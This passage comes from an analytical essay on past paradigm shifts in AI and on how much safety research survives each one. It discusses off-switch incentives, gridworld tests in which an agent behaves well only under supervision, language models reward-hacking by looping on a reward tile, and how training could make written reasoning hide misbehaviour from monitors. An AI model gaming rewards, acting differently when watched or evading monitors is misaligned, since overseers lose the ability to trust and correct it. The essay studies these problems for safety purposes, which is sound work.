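The argument rules out some of the methods that failed. Expert systems and capsules both had a lot of human knowledge built in, so we would expect them to do well early and then fall behind. But an agent that learns everything from rewards is about as general as a method can be. In 2019, its supporters could have blamed all its failures outside games on a lack of compute, and its supporters today can do the same. Most methods that look bad are bad, even though the trap can make a good one look bad too. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*,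 Gwern admits that many algorithms are universal in theory, including some that would need a computer bigger than the universe, and that the case for pretraining had never seemed convincing before GPT-3.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts more weight on the kind of hardware than on the amount. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors in the 1980s and 1990s had a single channel to memory, which made them very slow at the large multiplications that neural networks need. The special AI machines of the period mostly suited logic programs, as did the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog. Video game sales then funded the development of graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks. Google used 16,000 processor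 cores for its cat-recognising network in 2012, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

A new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Hooker's main recent example of a method this may have held back is capsule networks, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing one token at a time.

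People who backed a failed method can use Hooker's argument as an excuse. The Fifth Generation's engineers built machines for logic programs, and the method still lost. Spiking networks did not catch on even after IBM built a chip for them, though Fishman and Hancox-Li suggest that this is largely because they suit standard hardware so poorly. Capsules are a harder case because nobody knows how they would have done on chips that suited them, a difficulty Hooker acknowledges. She has since co-founded a company that is betting against the dominant approach, so she now has a commercial interest in the argument.

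Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, gives luck an even larger role. He argues that a cheaper and more mathematically coherent design could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012, and that the billions spent on deep learning would then have gone into improving that design. Contests had already brought older methods to human level at tasks such as recognising faces and fingerprints. If he is right, no signal could have identified the winner, because the outcome was not yet settled. I doubt that luck mattered this much. Deep networks had already displaced the standard method in speech recognition before the large investments arrived, and Donoho's alternative depends on what researchers worked out later.

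### Can experts pick the winning idea?

Experts may be better at judging specific papers than at predicting the future of a field, but they still often disagree. In 2014 the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44. They had 22 in common, or about half of the papers each accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about a quarter.

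Reviewers at the conference could recognise weak papers but could not tell which of the good ones would matter. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared reviewers' scores with citations over the next seven years. Among all accepted papers, the correlation was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes this to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, much as height would predict little about success among professional basketball players. Scores did predict citations among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced to other outlets.

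Citations measure popularity as well as quality. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on several benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best specialist in each area got 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked these people using the same 45 answers, which inflates their score.

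The specialists also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Each matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people flipping coins.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It chose correctly in 64.4% of the 45 pairs, only seven more pairs than the specialists' majority, and chance alone can easily move a score by 15 percentage points on a test that small. The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that something in the descriptions predicts success. Without the extra training, leading models did no better than chance. Mule and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller model, which chose correctly in 77.1% of pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. But the ideas in their main test came from the same years as those in the training data,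 so that test involved less forecasting.

Tests of whether someone can predict which method will do better on a benchmark don't measure the ability to foresee a shift. In 1995, a perfect forecaster on such a test would usually have chosen the support vector machine over the neural network, because support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day. Other tests measure agreement with experts' preferences. Anthropic built one called TASTE from 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. A model that agreed with the experts every time would repeat all their mistakes.

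*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 24 experts and 20 AI models chose experiments and learned from the results. They worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data, with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

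But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and a clear way to score the answers, whereas a new approach often does well at something nobody measures yet. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also used a model to classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. The results are good evidence that AI can explore a known direction efficiently, but very weak evidence about whether people or AI can choose a new one.

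### Are the signals getting weaker?

Google published the transformer's design in full, and OpenAI published its scaling laws before GPT-3 and its InstructGPT paper before ChatGPT. OpenAI was much more secretive about o1. These few cases don't establish a trend, and DeepSeek soon published a working recipe for a similar model. But if laboratories do become more secretive, published curves will be among the first signals to disappear. Forecasters will then depend more on hires and leaks, which are harder to interpret, as the first reports about Q* were.

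Published research may also be getting narrower. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unevenly their main keywords were distributed. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient was flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

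They also found 918,862 cases in which a researcher's main subject changed between AI, systems and theory, and 53.8% of these moves ended in AI. If equal numbers had entered and left AI, at most half of the moves could have ended there. There were therefore at least about 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it, which is a real shift but a smaller one than the 53.8% share suggests.

Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough reduces the variety of ideas from which the next one would come. They counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and stopped counting it after three years below that level. After each breakthrough, the number of ideas grew, then fell below the level their fitted curve predicted. The fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet.

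This is suggestive, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that a noun is not an idea, and that the data leave out unpublished work in industry. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary words long before 2017, so the biggest idea of that year might not have counted as new. The timing is also odd. Keyword concentration began to rise in the year the transformer paper came out, before most language researchers had noticed the paper. It had not moved after AlexNet, so it would have given no sign of the shift to deep learning.

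The evidence on peer review is more direct. In 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and other venues, reviewers' average confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists under such a rule, five of them very prolific, and the accepted papers came to cluster around the tastes of a few scientists. They chose the model's settings by hand and offer it only as an illustration.

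AI tools may also narrow the range of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study of the natural sciences in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%.

If fewer people work on alternatives, there will be fewer early results to notice, and less confident reviewers may be worse at noticing them. But it is also easier to see someone leave the dominant approach when nearly everyone else is working on it, which is why the departures of Sutton, LeCun and Tworek made news. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither publication data nor peer review can reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle.

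### Four cases are very few

A signal that came before all four shifts could still be unreliable. If the shifts were independent and the signal precedes a fraction $p$ of all shifts, the chance of seeing it before all four is $p^4$, which is still 5% when $p$ is only 47%. But these shifts were not independent. Each built on the ones before it, OpenAI was central to the last three, and Ilya Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and the research behind o1. If the four shifts are worth only two independent cases, a signal that precedes just 22% of shifts would have the same 5% chance.

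The lead times also depend on when one thinks the field accepted each shift. If it accepted pretrained transformers with BERT in late 2018, rather than after GPT-3, then Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's scaling laws came too late to be early signals.

Hindsight also affects the choice of signals, since nobody has searched the histories of forgotten methods as hard as those of the four winners. A fair test would require listing the signals and candidate methods in advance, including obscure methods, and then counting the failures along with the successes.

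## What happened to safety research at each shift

The signals of coming shifts were so weak that safety researchers could rarely know what kind of AI they would have to make safe. They studied the systems that existed at the time, or reasoned about ideal ones. Carry-over is the share of this work that stays useful when the dominant method changes.

### Ideal agents

Before 2012 no program was capable enough to serve as a model of advanced AI. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others reasoned about ideal agents instead. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and always picks the action with the highest expected number. This approach appealed to them because results about ideal agents might hold however engineers built the machine.

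One result concerned an agent's incentives around its off switch. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent (the numbers are invented). If shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by disabling the switch. If shutdown is worth 20, it gains by provoking its owners into pressing the switch. If shutdown is worth 10, the agent has an incentive to gamble. A risky plan with equal chances of 20 and 0 is normally worth 10, but if the agent can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, the plan is worth $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$.

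People still need AI systems that let their operators switch them off, so the problem remained. The mathematics was harder to apply, because a deep network has millions of weights and no utility function that anyone can inspect or adjust. Burden notes that economic pressure may still push developers towards systems that pursue goals, but that nothing guarantees it. Some of the theorists have changed their minds. Alex Turner was the main author of a theorem on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and try to survive. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* reports that Turner now considers the theorem a poor way to think about the problem.

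Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Theoretical work on the foundations of agency fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This looks like a collapse, but there were only about 34 safety papers in 2020 and nearly 1,300 in 2025, so the number of theoretical papers went from about six to about eight. The theorists carried on at much the same rate while the rest of the field grew nearly fortyfold around them. (They also published a good deal outside these conferences.)

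### Agents that learn from rewards

AlexNet did not change safety research straight away. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant rise in activity only from 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that researchers could study in existing systems, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The last column of the table below adds a rough counterpart for today's language models.

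| Problem | Cleaning robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase to finish sooner | Deletes a user's files while fixing a program |
| Reward hacking | Covers up messes so that it cannot see them | Writes answers that a reward model overrates |
| Scalable oversight | Can only occasionally ask people whether it threw away something they wanted | Writes more than people have time to check |
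| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in a socket | Rarely has to start with random actions |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits in a factory | Meets requests unlike those in its training |

Reinforcement learning was then the most exciting part of the field, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their problems made sense only within it, though they acknowledged that other approaches to AI were possible. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits their list with defining the technical agenda that led to later work on alignment, control and interpretability. This gives the list slightly too much credit for interpretability, which was not one of its five problems, although Chris Olah, one of Amodei's co-authors, became the best-known interpretability researcher.

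A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned eight safety problems into small games on grids of at most ten squares by ten. The agent sees a reward but not a second score, which measures what the designers wanted. In the "absent supervisor" game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, which carries a 30-point penalty, but the agent sees that penalty only when a supervisor is present, in half of the rounds. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the games, the safe route always earns 41, while the shortcut earns a visible 17 with the supervisor present and 47 without.

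| Behaviour | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe route | 41 | 41 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

An agent that learns to maximise its visible reward will therefore behave well only under supervision. This is a serious worry, and the game lets anyone test for it. But Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, scalable oversight and learning rewards from people, because these were harder to express as grids. All three became central to safety research on language models, so a newcomer who relied on the games to learn about the field would have missed much of what came next.

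In 2018 Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who both worked on the gridworlds paper, asked an audience in London how much of such work would still be useful after a change of paradigm. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* compares the problem to planning for road safety in the age of horses, when inventing brakes or seat belts for carriages would have helped the drivers of later cars but finding ways to remove manure would not. Leike and Krakovna thought their own work relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in the broad sense of an agent that acts in an environment and receives some reward. They said they would be "very surprised" if general AI fell outside that framework.

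They were about half right. Reinforcement learning shaped both chat assistants and reasoning models, but developers applied it only after pretraining, in which a model takes no actions and receives no rewards.

### Systems that learned from text first

GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted neither picture very well. They continued whatever text they received and had no explicit goal beyond that. They also made it less pressing that designers could not list everything a system should care about. The robot of 2016 might break a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, but a model trained on much of the internet has seen plenty of text showing that people don't want their things broken. Leike and Krakovna had already suggested that learning from people might provide some safety-relevant concepts "for free". A model that knows what people want may still not do it, but it is less likely to fail out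 of ignorance.

One tool that did not survive the change was the impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings. The simplest version subtracts $d(s_t, s_0)$, the distance between the current state of the world and the state at the start. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes made by anyone else. They suggested comparing the agent's effects with those of a passive agent or a safe policy, but any version requires describing the world as a list of numbers and finding a sensible way to measure the distance between two such lists. That is easy on a small grid but nearly impossible for an assistant that gives advice. RLHF uses a loosely related penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it measures changes in the model's choice of words, not in the world.

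A safety result about interruptions also became less applicable. Q-learning estimates how good each action is regardless of what the agent would have chosen, so an operator who sometimes overrides the agent's actions does not bias what it learns. Policy gradient methods, which directly make successful actions more likely, lack this property, though Leike and colleagues noted that a simple modification sometimes restores it. OpenAI and DeepSeek later used policy gradient methods to train InstructGPT and R1, so the result for Q-learning did not apply to that training.

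Research on the older kind of agent continued. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that safe reinforcement learning still made up a significant share of safety papers. One of the tools proposed in 2016 was also very successful. Dario Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the reward when people could judge only a few cases, and a year later he and one of those colleagues, Paul Christiano, helped turn the idea into RLHF.

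Reward hacking persisted through every change of method. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to four language models without describing the goals or rewards. In the absent supervisor game, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, close to the figures for an agent that always takes the shortcut. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. This is unsafe, but the game was built to detect agents that take the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. The models also had no warning about the tile on the shortcut.

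A game called Boat Race gives better evidence. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns its reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile, and wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps and got a hidden score of 48 without being told the goal. A related model without long reasoning scored −9, which rose to 22 when it was told the goal.

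Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the games. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough from the start to find a habit that earned reward, and they settled into it before trying anything safer. They explored too little, whereas the worry in 2016 was that agents would explore too boldly.

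### Interpretability from images to text

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. Their work is a good test of whether safety research carries over from one shift to the next, because some of them applied the same basic approach to two quite different kinds of network.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a convolutional network that recognises images. They found neurons that responded to curves, wheels or windows, and traced how connections between them formed small working parts, which they called circuits. A car-detecting neuron, for instance, responded to windows above and wheels below. To see what a neuron responded to, they could start with random pixels and gradually adjust them until the neuron became very active.

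That last tool did not transfer well to language, because nobody can adjust a word by a tiny amount, but the habit of reading weights as a mechanism did. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed very small transformers that had attention but no layers of ordinary neurons. They found a two-step circuit for repeating earlier text. For example, a passage might mention "Larry Jackel" and later repeat "Larry". An attention unit in the first layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A unit in the second layer then finds the word whose record contains "Larry", which is "Jackel", and raises the probability that "Jackel" comes next.

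Ordinary neurons, whose layers hold about two thirds of a large transformer's weights, were harder to interpret. Many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and even the image network had a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction that involves several neurons. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three concepts can share them at angles of 120 degrees. Each concept then interferes somewhat with the others ($\cos 120° = -0.5$), which does little harm if they rarely occur together.

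Some researchers responded by training additional networks to separate the mixed concepts. Anthropic also tried changing the transformer itself. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that using a different function inside each neuron raised the share of neurons a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance, though the change may have hidden other concepts more deeply.

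Studying neurons one at a time still works after the move to language models, but only for part of a model. Researchers have found some neurons in these models that have one clear meaning, but they have also found concepts spread across many neurons.

### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives safety researchers a record that a person or another program can check for signs of trouble. Few of them had planned for this. The people who first got models to do it mostly wanted higher scores in mathematics.

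Çağatan and Zhao's experiments show how useful reading a model's reasoning can be. In a game about interruptions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it did not avoid a tile that could switch it off. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Someone who saw only the score would have thought the model accepted interruption.

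In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning and how developers might lose it. They give two reasons why this reasoning should be informative. First, a transformer has a fixed depth, so on a hard enough problem it has to use its own text as working memory. Second, models learned from human writing and tend to think aloud even when they don't have to. The second reason is weaker, but it is the only one that applies to harmful acts that take little thought.

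Korbak and colleagues expect several kinds of pressure on this readability. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage clear language, and R1-Zero had already mixed English with Chinese. If developers also reward reasoning that looks acceptable, they may teach a model to leave out signs of misbehaviour. New designs could also reason in their internal state, as Meta's Coconut did, leaving few or no words to read. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model. They also accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, because a model's written reasoning does not always include what produced its answer.

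This gain came from one change of method, and another change could reverse it even if the safety researchers who relied on it made no mistake.

### How far behind safety research runs

José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried to measure how closely safety research follows the rest of AI. In an early survey, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, he, Martínez-Plumed and others wrote that the landmark papers had needed to focus on particular designs. Most safety work on reinforcement learning, for example, assumed that the agent and its environment take turns, but a robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes.

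Their follow-up, *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes 14 categories of technique, such as neural networks or planning, from 10 categories of artefact, the kinds of system people build with them, such as agents or chatbots. Using research and media documents from AI Topics, an archive run by the main American AI association, the paper compares how much attention each category received in AI generally and in safety work. According to the Alignment Newsletter, safety research followed about five years after a paradigm emerged and tended to neglect paradigms that were not dominant.

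The study counted anything about real-world problems with AI as safety research, so the five years may not apply to work on the most serious risks. It also came out in 2020, too early to cover assistants or reasoning models. But later evidence supports the finding of neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined 80 papers from 2022 to mid-2024 and found only two about alternatives to deep learning that might be safer by design.

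Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, argued in the newsletter that this concentration might be sensible. If the dominant paradigm has 50% of the research, it might account for 80% of future uses, and so deserve 80% of the safety work. He added that predicting the next paradigm is very hard, and that it may be more efficient to wait until one becomes dominant and then move people across, even if that takes five years. In the 2025 plan, he and his colleagues deal with the uncertainty in a related way. They aim for what they call an "anytime" approach, a set of measures that developers could put in place at any point.

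The weakness in the argument for waiting five years is that the field could shift again in that time. At the rate of the shifts since AlexNet, the chance of this is about 60%, so researchers who waited could arrive just as the field was moving on. How far this would set them back depends on the size of the shift. Someone who had spent 2022 studying reward models could still use most of that knowledge on reasoning models, while a specialist in Q-learning and interruptions had to start almost from the beginning.

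## How to prepare safety research for methods not yet known

If nobody can reliably foresee the next method, safety researchers have to decide how much effort to devote to the current one. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the method is to change before AI becomes dangerous, and how much of today's work would still be useful if it did.

### Known methods or the next one

In 2016, a year before he helped publish the method behind RLHF, Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that could match people but that developers would build from known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He claimed only that this had more than a 10% chance of happening, which was enough for his argument because researchers could start at once and because he expected any other advanced AI to share many of the same techniques.

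Christiano also put an upper limit on how much knowing the details in advance would help. If the most likely design has a 40% chance of being right, someone who works only on that design has a 40% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make their work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as valuable. He also guessed that an hour of safety work would matter about ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, and an early arrival would make it more likely that advanced AI uses known methods.

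Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought nobody could make such AI safe. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if this problem had none, people needed to find out early, because safety would then depend on developers coordinating to avoid a catastrophe.

His bet has held up so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are still deep networks. He expected most training to be reinforcement learning and left out pretraining on text, but reasoning models have made that expectation look more accurate than it did in 2020.

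Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the opposite bet in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never lead to superintelligence, but a different, "brain-like" method eventually will. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that same design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that the brain uses a much more powerful learning algorithm than today's, and that nobody knows how it works.

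Byrnes guesses that such a system could be trained on about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from a version that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over two years at most. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did, so researchers would have to solve most of the hard problems before the system impressed anyone. On this view, safety researchers have to prepare while the method still looks unimportant. Byrnes does so by studying how the brain's reward system produces kindness and other social instincts.

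Byrnes admits that these numbers are guesses, and neuroscience has been a poor guide to the next method. CIFAR in its proposal, Legg in his 2009 scenario and the makers of spiking chips all expected more from it than it delivered. Language models have also advanced further than Byrnes's essay suggested. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that nobody had solved despite a large prize, and he expected language models to remain research aids comparable to a search engine. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's models proved the hypothesis. The proof contradicts his comparison with a search engine, but not his point that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time.

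In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes told the podcaster Liron that he had stopped predicting a "plateau" for language models because they might keep improving in some ways and never in others. He was also glad for others to work on their safety. So he and Christiano disagree more about the odds than about whether both kinds of work should exist.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that anyone can usefully plan so far ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could have benefited from thinking about an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they think most benefits and harms come from deployment, which takes decades, so institutions will have time to adjust.

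This is a good argument against detailed forecasts, but it depends on the harm coming late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not protect against those. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe, and preparing in that way doesn't require a forecast of the method.

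The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander gives another reason to expect a new method to take less time. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that developers spent most of those years scaling up. They now have the chips, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. This applies only to methods that suit existing chips, but developers will probably prefer those.

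### Does work on small problems last?

In a parable from John Wentworth's *So you want to make marginal progress*, seven friends plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without a navigation app. While Alice looks for the main route, one friend plans a stretch along the coast and another finds a petrol station there. Alice then chooses an inland motorway, which makes both pieces of work useless. Another friend has noticed that only two easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles and has planned the last few miles from each, so her work is useful whichever route Alice picks.

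Wentworth argues that a solution to a side problem has to work with whatever solves the main one. Since nobody has solved the main problem of AI safety, he expects most small contributions to be worth nothing after the next change of method, which he thinks is certain to come before superintelligence.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that many fields don't work like this. People who improve the training data, network design and chips behind an AI model can mostly work separately, and their gains multiply. Medicine and mechanical engineering also advance through many small improvements. Wentworth answered that such fields have already solved their central problem. Greenblatt replied that people may not recognise when that has happened, and that AI might take over safety research before the field's methods change.

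Other readers found exceptions that Wentworth could partly accept. One said that someone who gives the inland route a 65% chance can sensibly plan for it. Wentworth agreed, and added that the hard case is when nobody can list the routes. Another suggested working on instruments, because few people would have guessed how much a better magnifying glass would do for medicine. A third said that a temporary fix can be valuable if it prevents a disaster until somebody finds a lasting solution.

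The history of safety research supports both sides. Impact penalties fell out of use as methods changed, while reward models and the practice of reading a network's weights lasted through at least one shift. Wentworth's test is useful for choosing among projects, but his claim that projects which fail it are worthless is too strong.

### A simple model

Let $p$ be the chance that the dominant method changes before the AI systems that matter most, and let $c$ be the carry-over, the share of present work that would remain useful. A unit of work on current methods is worth 1 if the method stays the same and $c$ if it changes. Its expected value is

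$$(1-p) + pc = 1 - p(1-c)$$

If $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, this comes to 0.8. Suppose a unit of method-independent work has the same value whether or not the method changes. It is then the better choice only if that value is more than 0.8. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

| Chance of a change ($p$) | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
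| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured $c$, and the simple waiting-time formulas give a chance of 24% to 60% for a shift within five years. But most of the thresholds are high, and method-independent work may well be worth less than 0.7 because it often cannot use experiments on real systems. The route with a 65% chance is the case $p = 0.35$ and $c = 0$, where work on the current method still has an expected value of 0.65.

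The model assumes that safety work matters equally whether or not the method changes. Suppose it matters $k$ times as much if the method changes. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{(1-p) + kpc}{(1-p) + kp}$$

Byrnes thinks that the next method will be much harder to make safe. If we represent this with $k = 3$ and keep $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Christiano thought that work mattered most if AI came soon, from known methods. If a change of method always meant that AI came late, his factor of ten would make $k = 0.1$ and raise the threshold to 0.97. Two people who agree on $p$ and $c$ can therefore give different advice because they disagree on $k$.

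Taken literally, the formula recommends putting all the effort into whichever kind of work has the higher value. That would be a mistake, because the tenth team to study a question usually adds less than the first. Suppose that a share $x$ of the field's effort goes to current methods and produces $0.8\sqrt{x}$, while the rest goes to method-independent work and produces $0.6\sqrt{1-x}$. The best split is

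$$x = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.64$$

The total is then 1.0, compared with 0.8 if everyone works on current methods. The best share for method-independent work rises only from 31% when $p = 0.2$ to 42% when $p = 0.6$, so people who disagree about the odds of a shift can still recommend similar mixtures. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but the best mixture includes both kinds of work under any formula with strongly diminishing returns.

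An individual researcher should also consider what everyone else is doing. In this example, if only 5% of the field did method-independent work, a little extra effort there would add about 3.3 times as much as the same effort on current methods.

### What preparation would cost

The table below compares six measures. The costs are rough judgements, apart from CIFAR's budget and the time for an outside assessment.

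| Measure | Cost | Past shift it would have helped with most |
|---|---|---|
| Stating problems without reference to a method | A few hours per paper | Pretrained transformers |
| Retesting safety tools on each new design | A small team with modest compute | Pretrained transformers |
| Small grants for work on minority methods | About $500,000 a year, as at CIFAR | Deep learning |
| A watch list with agreed triggers | Part-time work for a few people | Reasoning models |
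| Early access for outside researchers | About half a person-year per assessment, plus the company's cooperation | Reasoning models |
| A reserve of people and compute | Highest of the six | Assistants |

The easiest measure is for researchers to state safety requirements separately from the methods they study. The finding that interruptions do not bias Q-learning lost much of its relevance when developers moved to other algorithms, but the underlying requirement, that a system should not learn to avoid being stopped, applies to any method. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* recommends stating which techniques and kinds of system each safety issue applies to, so that gaps become visible. The essay *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* makes a similar case for working on obstacles that many plans share, since these will probably remain obstacles when events upset any particular plan.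 Requirements written to cover every method can be too vague to test, such as "The system should do what people want."

Retesting safety tools on new designs would show which ones still work. Anthropic's researchers published their framework for transformer circuits in 2021, four years after the transformer paper, and routinely trying tools on every promising design might have shortened that gap. Hybrids with state-space layers and models that reason in their internal state are good candidates now. If monitoring catches much less misbehaviour in a small model of either kind, developers should know before anyone builds a large one. These tests would also give the first real estimates of $c$.

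The argument for small grants is that researchers crowd into popular areas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the decades-long neglect of neural networks and an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more trouble gaining attention in fields that published more. CIFAR's programme achieved a lot on a small budget by supporting the right people, though nobody has counted the similar programmes that failed.

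Grants can also do harm if they bring a dangerous method closer. Byrnes considers the search for a replacement for language models the most dangerous kind of AI research, and he notes that people who do it often describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust. A safety funder should therefore pay people to study how a minority method could go wrong, not to make it more capable. Christiano set a similar condition in *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals. He wanted projects that would advance safety more than they advance AI in general, and he expected to fund topics outside the usual research paradigms or people with unusual backgrounds.

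A watch list would name the candidate methods and the results that should prompt action. For example, several safety teams could agree to retest their tools within a month if a model that reasons without words beats ordinary reasoning models on two unrelated kinds of task. Requiring two kinds would prevent some false alarms. Agreeing in advance matters because people can easily explain away a surprising result afterwards. Minerva's mathematics score in June 2022 could have prompted action under such a list more than two years before o1, but a list of benchmark results would probably have missed ChatGPT.

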